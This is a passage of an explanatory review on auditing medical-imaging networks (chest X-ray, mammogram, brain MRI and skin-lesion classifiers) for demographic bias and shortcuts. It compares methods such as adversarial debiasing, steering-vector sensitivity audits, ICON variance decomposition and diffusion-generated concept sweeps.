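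An earlier version of the method does report gaps between patient groups. *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) used 137,985 chest X-rays from 73,372 patients and 34,134 mammograms from 17,393 patients, all from Emory University Hospital. In their poster, the X-ray patients were 52% Black and 48% White, and the mammogram patients were Black, White or Asian. The X-ray network classified images as showing three lung conditions or no finding, and the mammogram network graded breast density on a four-point scale. Correa and colleagues chose the layers by deleting 10% of a layer's filters and measuring how much worse the network became at predicting race, rather than using concept vectors.

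Each training step makes two passes, with different losses:

first pass: L = L_task + λ × L_race

second pass: L = −λ × L_race

L_task is the error on the medical task, L_race is the error in predicting race, and λ is 0.53 in both passes. The first pass trains the network on the task and race together, and the second makes it worse at predicting race. If the formulas are taken literally, the two race terms nearly cancel. For example, if L_race moves a shared weight by 0.1 in the first pass, it moves that weight back by about 0.1 in the second. The usual form of adversarial training avoids this by using L_race to improve only the race branch and applying the reversed version to the shared layers. The code may do the same, but the published formulas do not make this clear.

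Correa and colleagues measured fairness by dividing a group's detection rate by the rate for White patients, and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Among the X-ray findings, only edema (fluid in the lungs) was outside this range. Retraining the selected layers lowered the ratio for edema from 1.33 to 1.11, while the area under its ROC curve fell from 0.898 to 0.883.

For Asian women with low-density breasts, the ratio fell from 3.37 to 1.67, which is still far from acceptable. The starting figure is also hard to believe. Detection rates can't exceed 100%, so it implies a rate of at most 30% for White women, but the network correctly identified 86% of fatty breasts, the lowest density grade, across all patients. If the ratio refers to that grade, both figures can be right only if White women made up less than about a fifth of those images, although they were 46% of all mammogram patients.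 The researchers may have inverted the ratio, in which case the network performed badly for Asian women.

This ratio must be based on few patients. The test set held about 260 Asian women, of whom fewer than 30 would have fatty breasts if they resembled the other patients. The actual number is probably lower, because Asian women tend to have denser breasts. The network's overall detection rate for fatty breasts also fell from 86% to 68%, although its ROC area hardly changed. Part of the improvement in fairness may therefore have come from the network doing worse on the group it had previously done better on.

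The 2021 experiments don't include concept scores either, so this work doesn't test whether a lower score goes with a smaller gap. The artefact corrections of Pahde and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does, since they reduced a vision transformer's concept sensitivity to zero but barely changed its errors.

A developer can also reduce the gap directly. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022), one method reduced a 13-point gap in pneumonia detection between ethnic groups to an average of zero. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and specificity, fell from 0.74 to 0.73. The 2026 review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* describes a study in which oversampling during training cut the racial difference in missed cases by 75% without materially changing the area under the ROC curve. Neither approach needs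 a concept vector, but both need reliable diagnoses for every group.

### A planted sex imbalance that words did not reveal

In the workshop paper *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) tested whether an audit can find a demographic bias using words alone. They used the vision-language model CLIP and a medical counterpart, UniMedCLIP. They trained a logistic regression to detect an enlarged heart from the image activations, then approximated its coefficients by a weighted sum of word vectors. A large positive weight on "globular", for example, suggests that a globular heart counts towards the diagnosis.

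Bertolini and colleagues started from 1,000 chest X-rays and introduced biases into one class at a time. When they brightened or darkened images, both CLIP and UniMedCLIP gave weight to a word that described the change. When they blurred images, CLIP gave more weight to "blurred", but UniMedCLIP's weights hardly changed. They then made men increasingly common among the patients with enlarged hearts and less common among the others, in steps up to 25%. This should have raised the weight on "male" and lowered the weight on "female", but neither changed much. They suspect that the word "female" does not match the features that distinguish women's X-rays.

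If so, the same problem affects any audit that derives its concept vector from a typed word, including the betting tests of Teneggi and Sulam. Alternatively, the classifier may never have learned to use sex. It had at most 800 training images, and imbalanced data does not always lead a classifier to learn a shortcut. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor would have to check whether men and women with similar hearts received different predictions.

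The models do encode sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on 480 images. A probe on the model's activations recognised demographic attributes better than the radiologists did. An explanation that gives "female" a weight near zero is therefore not evidence that the model lacks this information.

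### Writing an audit requirement

A score is useful in an audit only if someone has decided beforehand what it should be. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, set out a procedure for this. They built it for language models and tested it on simulated decisions about criminal cases, loans, university admissions and medical questions. Its six steps are:

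1. Describe where the model will work, who will use it, and what its inputs and outputs are.
2. Choose a concept and state whether the output must be *invariant* to it or *depend* on it.
3. Write test inputs that fit this setting, without explicit mentions of the concept.
4. Find the concept's vector in the model's activations.
5. Move each activation along the vector and record the output.
6. Compare the average effect with a threshold.

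In step 5, the auditor first moves an activation *h* to a neutral position and then towards one end of the concept:

h′ = (h − ρ × v̂) + λ × v

Here v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far the activation lies along it from the average neutral input. The vector *v* has the same direction but a length chosen so that λ = −1 and λ = 1 mark the two ends of the concept, such as masculine and feminine. The auditor tries values of λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope of this line is the average concept sensitivity, S̄, and the two kinds of requirement are:

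- **Invariance:** |S̄| ≤ ε
- **Dependence:** |S̄| ≥ ε

The auditor chooses the threshold ε. Suppose the average predicted probability of a bad loan is 0.30 at the masculine end, 0.31 in the middle and 0.32 at the feminine end. The slope is 0.01, so the model passes an invariance requirement with ε = 0.02.

Both formulas have gaps that an auditor should close. The invariance test uses an average, so opposite effects can cancel. If the concept raises the output by 0.1 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, S̄ = 0 and the model passes. Limiting the average absolute slope would catch this. The dependence formula ignores direction, so an admissions model that favours *low* grades would pass a requirement to depend on grades. Dropping the absolute value and requiring S̄ ≥ ε fixes this.

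The verdict can also depend on which vector is used. For Saul-7B, a legal language model, a step towards the "Black" end of the race vector raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points when Cyberey and colleagues built the vector from texts in two dialects, and by 4.6 points when they used texts about racial identity. With a threshold of 10 points, the model would fail only with the first vector. They attribute the difference to the vectors' different layers and scales. When they instead described the speaker as Black or white in the prompt, the conviction rate was 14.7 points *lower* for Black speakers. They regard such prompt tests as less reliable because results changed a lot with the wording. But the opposite results also mean that moving an activation may not reproduce what the model does with real text.

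Most of the framework would carry over to image networks. The auditor can still describe the setting, state the requirement and set the threshold before seeing any results. RCAV already moves an activation by a fixed amount and runs the remaining layers. The scale of λ would need a new definition, since Cyberey and colleagues derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to gendered words. An auditor of X-ray classifiers could set −1 and 1 to the average positions of male and female patients along the vector.

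Neutral test inputs are the hardest part to transfer from text to X-rays. Replacing "she" with "they" removes the explicit marker from a text, but nobody can edit the patient's sex out of an X-ray. Moving the activation to the middle of the "female" vector removes only the information in that direction, and Yeonsu Kim and colleagues could still detect sex after removing its linear component.

### When dependence on sex or age is justified

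In their medical task, Cyberey and colleagues left out gender questions in which sex could affect the clinical outcome, but an auditor of X-ray networks can't leave out patients whose sex could affect theirs. An accurate probability of disease may have to depend on a patient's sex or age, even when two images look alike. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, and the disease affects 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones. By Bayes' theorem, a patient with the shadow has a 17% chance of disease if younger and a 47% chance if older, so a network that gives both the same probability is wrong about at least one of them.

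Whether the network should use age depends on where the 2% and 8% come from. If the disease really becomes more common with age, using it helps both groups. If doctors tested older patients more thoroughly and missed cases in younger ones, the network would learn to miss such cases too. Age may also stop being a valid guide at a hospital with different patients, and an attribute that was medically useful in training would then be a shortcut. Sex can become a shortcut in the same way, as in the brain-scan case below.

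Race is more contentious. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* argues that algorithms should not use protected attributes such as race as features. Glocker and colleagues cite work showing that a fair model may sometimes need characteristics related to group membership, as network B does. The survey's rule is hard to apply to mammograms because breast density, which the mammogram network has to grade, differs on average between racial groups. A network that loses all information related to race may therefore also lose information about density.

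Accuracy and equality can also conflict. Yang and colleagues found that for "no finding", networks with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. No audit method can determine which matters more. Clinicians can judge whether an attribute changes the risk of disease or its appearance in an image, but the choice also affects patients and may be subject to law. Cyberey and colleagues' framework derives requirements from the model's intended function, regulations or the interests of those affected. This suggests that a hospital's clinicians, patient representatives and whoever is legally responsible should agree on the requirement before the auditor runs the test, because a developer who sets it afterwards can choose a threshold that the network already meets.

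### What concept sensitivity adds to error rates

Concept sensitivity is most useful when the diagnoses themselves are biased. Suppose doctors recorded a disease in all 100 men who had it but in only 80 of 100 women, and a network reproduces these records perfectly. Its detection rate measured against the records is 100% for both sexes, but it detects only 80% of the women who have the disease. If the doctors required stronger signs before diagnosing a woman and the network learned to do the same, its logit for the disease falls as an activation moves towards "female". An accurate concept vector can reveal this even though error rates calculated from the records cannot.

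But the doctors might have applied the same standard to everyone and missed the 20 women because their signs were fainter. The network could then learn one rule for both sexes, as network A did, and have almost no sensitivity to "female". The auditor would need better diagnoses, for example from a second kind of scan, to discover the gap.

The vector is also harder to trust for demographic attributes than for an artefact such as a timestamp. Male and female patients in an X-ray collection may differ in body size, age, illnesses and position during imaging, and a "female" vector can encode any of these differences. Balancing the example images for age and known illnesses removes only some of the confounding. An auditor who finds a high score should therefore compare the network's outputs for men and women who are similar in these respects.

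## Two brain-scan models and the problem of correlated concepts

In brain-scan research, almost every concept an auditor might want to test has the problem of confounded vectors. Older people, for example, are more likely to be retired, to have high blood pressure and to react slowly. An auditor who tests these concepts one at a time may therefore find that a network seems to rely on all of them. *Auditing deep neural networks for shortcuts by decomposing layer-wise representations using concepts* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring all the concepts together. The paper uses this method, called Independent Canonical Concept decomposition (ICON), to audit two brain-scan networks. The preprint has been revised since it appeared in August 2026, and some of its figures have changed.

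### Why testing one concept at a time gives false positives

Rane and colleagues argue that linear probes and concept vectors misattribute to a concept the effects of whatever is correlated with it, because both methods start by testing whether a concept can be read from a layer and consider each concept alone. The same problem occurs in ordinary regression when a researcher leaves out a predictor and the coefficient of a correlated one includes its effect.

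There is strong evidence that probes can recover a concept even when it could not help the model in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*'s language-model experiments, probes on one type of model recovered a verb's tense with 82.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8% after training in which tense could not help, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When the same type of model started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

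With TCAV, the error comes from the concept vector, as in the ruler and dim-lighting examples. People with high blood pressure are older on average, so a "high blood pressure" vector, whether pattern-based or not, partly represents age and can score high in a network that uses only age.

Rane and colleagues also object that an auditor cannot easily compare scores between layers, or between a yes-or-no concept such as sex and a measurement such as blood pressure. They add that separate scores do not show how much of the network's behaviour the whole list of concepts leaves unexplained.

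### How ICON divides the variance

ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. The auditor first rescales every concept, the outcome and every unit in the layer to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method then has three steps:

1. **Find shared components.** Partial least squares looks for a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome, and a weighted sum of the activations, that have the largest possible covariance. It subtracts this pair from the data and looks for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The resulting components are uncorrelated with one another.
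2. **Measure each component.** Let c be a component's mixture of concepts, β the slope that links it to the matching mixture of activations, and γ the list of numbers showing how strongly each unit follows that mixture. The component's share of the variance in the layer H is β² × ‖γ‖² × Var(c) / Var(H).
3. **Divide each component among the concepts.** The concept with the largest squared weight in the component goes first and takes all the variance it can explain. The second gets only what it adds to the first, and so on. Statisticians call this a sequential, or Type I, sum of squares.

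A concept's score is the sum of its shares over all components. The unexplained share is whatever the components don't explain, so it and the scores always add up to 1.

For example, a layer might have a single unit, and two concepts, sex and body weight, might have a correlation of 0.6. If the unit depends only on sex and its correlation with sex is 0.8, its correlation with weight is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. When the auditor tests the concepts separately, sex explains 0.8² = 64% of the unit's variance and weight explains 0.48² = 23%. The result for weight is a false positive, because the unit doesn't depend on weight.

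In ICON, the coefficients in the mixture are proportional to the two correlations, which gives 0.86 × sex + 0.51 × weight. The covariance of this mixture with the unit is 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.51 × 0.48 = 0.93, and its variance is 1 + 2 × 0.86 × 0.51 × 0.6 = 1.53. The component's share is 0.93² / 1.53, or about 57%. Sex has the larger coefficient, so it goes first. Once sex is known, weight adds nothing, so sex gets the whole 57% and weight gets 0.

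ICON removes the false positive, but it reports 43% as unexplained when the true figure is 36%. The mixture includes weight, so it matches the unit slightly less well than sex alone would. This dilution can be larger when the list contains many correlated concepts.

### A simulation in which the right answer is known

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small pictures from 16 attributes, such as the position and colour of a shape. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 affect the picture, 60 have no effect of their own but are correlated with one of the 15, and 25 have no influence at all. They trained 90 networks, gave each method 30 concepts and 500 pictures, and found the true importance of each concept by changing it in the simulator.

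The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the estimated shares. If two concepts truly have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and a method gives them 0.5 each, the error is 0.1. At the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the logit, ICON's error was 0.15, slightly worse than the 0.14 of partial R², which is the drop in explained variance when the auditor removes a concept from a regression that contains all the others. (An earlier version of the preprint gives figures within 0.01 of these.)

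Much of ICON's advantage comes from how it handles correlated concepts. As their correlation with a concept that mattered rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance they received grew by a factor of at least 7 with a linear probe but at most 1.3 with ICON. ICON was also more accurate with long lists of concepts. When Rane and colleagues supplied all 100 concepts, the probe's error at the layer before the logit reached 0.72, while ICON's stayed at or below 0.22. With only 5 or 10 concepts, simpler regression methods did as well as ICON.

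These results support ICON as a measure of what a layer encodes, but ICON had no advantage at the output, which matters most for measuring reliance. In the simulation, concepts that affected the picture but were irrelevant to the prediction held 72% to 84% of the true importance in the earlier of the two inner layers, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. Even if ICON's scores at the earlier layer were perfectly accurate, an auditor who read them as reliance would attribute most of it to concepts irrelevant to the prediction.

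*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. A small network learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and did both perfectly on new data. In its second-to-last layer, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. A method based on variance would therefore rate the simple feature about ten times as important, although both played the same role in the next step. Similar imbalances appeared when one feature was more common in the data or when the network learned it first.

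The simulation also leaves out the hardest case for an audit, in which a network uses two correlated concepts. The 15 concepts that affect the picture are independent of one another, and the 60 correlated ones have no effect. So whenever two correlated concepts could explain the same variance, it is correct to attribute all of it to one of them, as ICON does.

### A microscope circle in skin images

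The second test used the ISIC 2019 skin images and a VGG16 network. Rane and colleagues made versions of the dataset in which 10% to 90% of the melanoma images contained an artefact that imitates the view through a microscope lens. They trained one network on each version and another on images without the artefact. They scored 18 items together, nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, and divided each method's scores by their sum.

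As a first check for false positives, the researchers audited the network that had never seen the microscope artefact, using datasets in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.93. At the last two layers, ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the total importance on every dataset. The linear probe and two versions of TCAV, with classifier-based and pattern-based vectors, gave it between 5% and 12%. The probe's score rose with the correlation, so the score partly measured the auditing dataset instead of the network.

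The second check used a timestamp that no network had seen in training. The researchers made it increasingly common on images that had the microscope artefact, and audited a network that relied somewhat on the artefact. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the score from classifier-based vectors varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the auditing dataset.

Rane and colleagues count any appreciable score here as a false positive because a network cannot have learned to use an artefact that was absent from its training data. This is reasonable but not certain, since an unfamiliar dark border or line of digits can still change a network's output. They could have checked this by adding the artefact to clean images and counting how many predictions changed, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

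Dividing by the sum also makes the other methods look worse than they are. If a method gave all 18 items the same score, each item's share would be 5.6%, so a share of 5% means only that the artefact scored no higher than average. The division affects the third test more. When the researchers compared networks with increasing reliance on the artefact, ICON's share rose from about 0 to 0.44, while the other methods' shares changed by only 0.02 to 0.15. Without the division, the scores from the probe and the pattern-based vectors also rose, though mostly between the clean network and the one trained with the artefact in 10% of melanomas. The two checks for false positives gave similar results with or without the division.

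An auditor should also check how much variance the 18 items leave unexplained, because the division removes that information. In the hidden layers, they left about 80% or more unexplained, so a divided share of 0.44 there would be less than 9% of the layer's actual variance.

### Binge drinking or sex

An earlier study had predicted binge drinking from the brain scans of European adolescents. Rane and colleagues tested whether a network could do the same for older adults in the UK Biobank, a British health study. Their roughly 6,000 participants reported binge drinking either at least weekly or never, and the two groups had similar ages. A three-dimensional ResNet-18 classified 60.0% of held-out participants correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. At face value, this suggests a weak but real sign of drinking in the brain.

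ICON pointed to a different explanation. Among the 30 concepts and the outcome, binge drinking, sex explained about 39% of the variance in the final layer and binge drinking explained almost none. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to binge drinking, body mass index, addiction and self-harm too, so it didn't rule out that the network had learned something about drinking. The probe's result for binge drinking is weak evidence of that, because the output of any network that is right 60% of the time predicts the outcome better than chance, whatever information the network uses.

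Men were more common among the binge drinkers, and the correlation between sex and the outcome was about 0.23. The two groups were roughly equal in size and there were about as many men as women, so guessing the outcome from sex alone would be right in (1 + 0.23) / 2 = 61.5% of cases. The network's accuracy of 60.0% is no better, so sex could account for all of its apparent success.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. A second architecture trained on the original sample had reached 61.2% accuracy, and sex explained about 46% of the variance in its final layer. The problem therefore probably comes from the data and not from one architecture.

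This is good evidence that most of the accuracy depended on sex, but weaker evidence that all of it did. With about 1,200 test participants, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.4 points, so 53.3% is more than two standard errors above chance. The remaining accuracy above chance might come from a faint trace of drinking or from another confounder. Retraining also produces a new network, which may have learned something the first one had not. Measuring the original network's accuracy among men and women separately, where sex cannot improve its predictions, would be a more direct check. If accuracy fell to 50% in both groups, the auditor could attribute the original result to sex without retraining.

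About 60% of the variance in the first network's final layer remained unexplained, so "sex dominated" means only that sex dominated among the listed concepts. If the network responds to head size, which was not listed and differs between men and women, ICON will attribute to sex the variance that both explain. Head size would be just as much a shortcut as sex for predicting drinking, but an engineer who wants to correct the network would need to know which one the network uses.

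### What a brain-age network predicts besides age

The second network predicts a person's age from a brain scan. Researchers use the difference between predicted and actual age, called the brain-age gap, as a marker of brain health, on the theory that a brain ages faster if it looks older than it is. Rane and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses and tested it on 5,000 others. Its predictions were off by 2.89 years on average, with an R² of 0.75.

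According to ICON, age explained about 77% of the variance in the output and about 22% remained unexplained, leaving roughly 1% for the other 30 concepts. The 77% is close to what the R² implies. The squared correlation between predicted and actual age cannot be lower than the R², so age alone must explain at least 75% of the variance in the predictions. An earlier version of the preprint gave 63% for age and 36% unexplained for networks with the same accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the R². A likely cause is the dilution in the worked example, where a correlated concept made the unexplained share too large.

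The unexplained 22% is roughly the variation in predicted age among people of the same age, which is the brain-age gap after adjustment for age, so it does not necessarily indicate a missing shortcut. ICON therefore suggests that 30 concepts, including blood pressure, body mass index and mental-health history, together explain little of the gap. This is evidence against treating the gap as a measure of those concepts, though a diagnosis that only 2% of participants have could not explain much variance anyway.

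The linear probe ranked the concepts very differently, with employment status far ahead of the rest. To find out which method was right, the researchers built test sets for the top five concepts from each. For sex, they drew a set with equal numbers of men and women in each two-year age band, so that sex no longer carried information about age. They compared the network's error on this set with its error on a control set that had the same ages but kept the usual correlation between sex and age. If the network used sex as a stand-in for age, its error should be higher on the balanced set. The table gives the results from the earlier version, with scores for the last hidden layer.

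| Concept | Probe score | ICON score | Change in error, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.360 | 0.000 | could not be tested |
| Sex | 0.108 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Reaction time | 0.082 | 0.001 | +0.010 |
| Household income | 0.072 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.072 | 0.001 | +0.038 |
| Alcohol use | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.031 |
| Date of the scan | 0.001 | 0.004 | could not be tested |
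| Position of the scanner table | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.069 |

None of the six changes was significant, and the largest was less than a month. Employment status and scan date were too closely tied to age for this test. The youngest age bands, for example, include no retired people, so balancing employment status there is impossible.

The test could have missed moderate effects. Rane and colleagues accepted sets with as few as 200 people. At that size, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 years in the individual errors, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 years, so a real change of 0.3 years would usually not be significant. The results rule out heavy reliance on sex or income, but the model could still rely on them a little.

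The revised version adds a conditional independence test, which checks whether the prediction still varies with a concept once age and the other seven concepts in the table are known. The researchers used random forests to predict both the network's output and the concept from these variables, then tested whether the two sets of prediction errors were correlated. They ran the test on 3,738 people for each of five networks, trained on different splits of the data, and called a concept significant only if its p-value was below 0.0063 for all five.

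Systolic blood pressure narrowly failed, since the largest of the five networks' p-values was 0.0065. The five results are not independent, because the networks shared test participants and much of their training data. But an auditor should still read these low p-values as a hint of a small dependence on blood pressure rather than as evidence of none. Such a dependence would be one of the more interesting findings, because high blood pressure can damage the brain, and the brain-age gap is supposed to detect that kind of damage.

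After adjustment for age, the earlier version reports a small but significant association between scan date and the prediction, and none for employment status. ICON had ranked scan date first among the concepts other than age, while it was not in the probe's top five. Rane and colleagues traced the association to the network's training. Scanner settings dominated the early layers of the untrained network, and a trace of them remained in the output after age became dominant. The association is too small to matter for most uses, but ICON led the researchers to it after the probe had missed it.

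### What the strongest concept can hide

ICON lowers false positives by giving shared variance to the strongest concept, but when a network uses two correlated concepts, this rule can hide the weaker one. In the earlier single-unit example, sex and body weight had a correlation of 0.6. If the unit instead responds to both, with a coefficient of 0.5 for weight and 0.4 for sex, together they explain 65% of its variance. The table compares four ways of dividing this variance and repeats the first example. It leaves out the dilution.

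| Rule | Uses sex only: sex | Uses sex only: weight | Uses both: sex | Uses both: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Average over both orders | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Each concept last (partial R²) | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In the second case, the network relies on sex almost as much as on weight, but ICON gives sex less than a fifth of weight's score. With a correlation of 0.9, sex would get a score of only 0.03. The order is also fragile, because if chance variation in the auditing dataset put sex slightly ahead of weight, their scores would roughly swap.

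The third rule is the Shapley value, which *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes under its older name, LMG. It averages a variable's contribution to the regression over every order in which the variables could enter. According to *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022), it gives two variables equal shares as their correlation approaches 1. It would have revealed the use of sex in the second case, but it would have falsely assigned 0.12 to weight in the first.

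Rane and colleagues chose their rule for finding shortcuts, where a long list of false leads wastes an engineer's time. The rule limits false leads at the risk of missing real dependences, which is the wrong trade-off for a fairness audit, where missing a dependence on sex or race can be the more serious error. Body size, illness and income are all correlated with protected attributes, and any of them could be credited with the shared variance. So could the outcome, which is also a candidate concept. If a disease is more common in women and the network is fairly accurate, the diagnosis will usually enter before sex and be credited with the variance they share, even if the network raises the logit for every woman.

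This also complicates the researchers' advice to supply as many concepts as possible. In the second case, sex scores 0.49 when it is the only concept on the list and 0.10 when weight is added. A developer who wanted a low score for sex could get one by adding a closely correlated concept. The auditor should therefore fix the list in advance and report what a protected attribute explains when it enters first and when it enters last. With scores of 0.49 and 0.10, the auditor cannot tell from the data how much the network depends on sex, and reporting only one score would hide that uncertainty.

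Small groups should be checked separately, because a concept's share of the variance depends on how common the concept is in the auditing dataset. Suppose a network adds 3 to the logit of every patient from one ethnic group, and everything else contributes a variance of 4. If the group makes up half of the patients, membership accounts for 36% of the logit's variance. If it makes up 2%, the share is about 4%, even though the network still adds 3 to each member's logit.

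Rane and colleagues acknowledge three limits of ICON. First, it is linear. If a network's output rises when blood pressure is either unusually high or unusually low, its correlation with blood pressure can be zero, and ICON counts the effect in the unexplained share. Second, ICON does not discover concepts missing from the list, and an auditor cannot tell from the unexplained share whether a concept is missing or encoded in a nonlinear way. Third, ICON works from observed correlations, and the researchers leave open when its scores can be read as causes. They recommend treating a high score as a hypothesis to test by retraining or with new data, as they did for binge drinking. A low score for a protected attribute needs to be tested in the same way.

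## Melanoma classifiers tested against controls with known answers

An auditor can also test a concept by changing it in the image and measuring the output, as the ink study did. Ink is easy to add to a photograph. A realistic blood vessel is not, but a generative model, which is a network that produces new images, can attempt it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) proposed this approach in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f(I) as

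CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present without changing anything else in the image.

The researchers demonstrated the idea with pictures of a single bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, but the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero, yet its TCAV score was 1.0. A "green" vector trained on such pictures can partly represent vertical bars, which could explain the score. A sensitivity too small to change any prediction could also produce it.

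The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that TCAV captures only an association between a concept and the prediction. That conclusion is slightly too harsh, because TCAV also uses the gradient of the output.

Generated images can also be confounded. Goyal and colleagues warn that an image generator trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles appear together may add a car when asked for a bicycle, so the measured effect combines the effects of both objects. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested their image-editing audit on classifiers with a known training target before using its results for melanoma classifiers.

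### Seven adjustable concepts

The audit uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Rahman and colleagues trained the model on the ISIC 2020 skin images. It takes seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded or scarred). The training values for these numbers came from another network, not from experts.

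To audit a classifier, the researchers fix the starting noise and the values of six of the seven concepts, then generate a series of images in which the remaining concept rises from 0 to 1. They call the adjustable input a knob and the series a sweep. They record the classifier's melanoma logit for each image and measure the effect as the change from the first image to the last, so a rise from −1.0 to 2.1 is an effect of 3.1. The main results average this effect over 128 sweeps per knob, half starting from the concept values of real benign images and half from those of real melanomas. The researchers used two further sets of starting values, built from extreme values for each class, only to test the audit.

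At first, between 78.5% and 84.8% of a test batch of generated images fell outside the colour range that contains 99% of real images. The researchers traced this to the average level of the starting noise in each colour channel, and adjusting that level reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Without this correction, the audit would have been hard to interpret, because the melanoma classifiers respond to colour. Changing only the target colour of a generated image shifted their logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

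A second network, trained on expert labels, measured how much each knob changed each concept in the images. Each of four knobs (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures) raised its own concept more than any other knob did. But a knob can meet this criterion and still change other concepts. The pigmentation knob raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised streaks by 3.2 and blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The regression knob raised veil by 2.2, and the vascular knob lowered pigment network by 1.1. A classifier that responds to the pigmentation sweep may therefore be responding to pigmentation, streaks or veil.

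The judging network can also be wrong. On 200 images from another hospital, it recognised streaks, regression and veil well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.84 to 0.92. But it barely distinguished atypical from typical pigment networks (0.58), which is the distinction that matters for melanoma. The 200 images had no expert labels for vascular structures or pigmentation, so they could not serve as an outside check on two of the four best knobs.

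### A positive control that learned the wrong concept

For the first positive control, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the quarter of the images with the highest pigmentation labels from the quarter with the lowest. They built the second in the same way for blue-whitish veil. Before running the audit, they wrote a rule for passing into the code. The knob for a control's own concept had to have the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of the four sets of starting values. The pigmentation control passed for all four sets, but the veil control failed for all four, which made the audit invalid under that rule.

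The control was at least partly at fault. Hardly any of these images shows a veil, with a median veil label of 0.0004 and only 41 of 33,126 images labeled 0.5 or more. Even if all 41 had been in the training set, they would have made up less than 4% of the "high veil" group. The rest of that group had slightly higher labels for other reasons, and the two groups differed far more in visible vessels than in veil (see the first section). The audit results fit this explanation, since the vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the control's logit by 4.9, while the veil knob raised it by only 1.2.

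TCAV passed the same control in six of eight settings, which was enough under its own rule. But the test was circular, so this result doesn't show that TCAV works better. The example images for the "veil" vector came from the same labels as the control, so they also showed more vessels, and the vector matched the classifier because both had the same error.

The veil test might have failed even with a better control, because the veil knob did not reliably change veil more than the other knobs did. Even a classifier that detected veil perfectly might have responded most to the pigmentation knob, in which case the audit would have failed again.

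### Matched pairs

The researchers then built controls from matched pairs. For each image with a high label for the target concept, they looked for an image with a low label that had the same diagnosis and similar labels for the other six concepts. They standardised those six labels, used them to find the nearest unused candidate, and usually dropped the image if that candidate was more than 0.5 away. The members of the final pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.158 in any other concept.

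They did this for the four concepts with the best knobs, training three ResNet-50 classifiers and one vision transformer classifier for each. The audit recovered the target of all 16 classifiers. The target knob raised the logit by 3.1 to 8.8.

The same network supplied the labels for these pairs and for the generator, so the controls and the knobs could still have shared an error. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from the second network. The audit recovered all 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. Regression structures were too rare to test, with 37 training pairs instead of the required 50.

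This is good evidence, but the counts make it look stronger than it is:

- The four controls for a concept use the same pairs and differ only in random seed or architecture. The researchers accordingly treat the concept, not the control, as the unit of validation, which leaves four successes with the first set of labels and three with the second.
- The two labelling networks learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may share mistakes. Pairs that one network judged to be balanced differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in another concept according to the other network.
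- The researchers set the rules for matched controls after the first rule had failed. They fixed each rule before the run that tested it, but did not register any of them externally.

Researchers also know what a control classifier was trained to recognise, but not how it does so. A classifier trained to recognise high pigmentation might rely on the lesion's overall darkness. If the pigmentation knob also darkens lesions, the control passes even though neither the classifier nor the knob isolates what a dermatologist means by irregular pigmentation.

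### TCAV on the same controls

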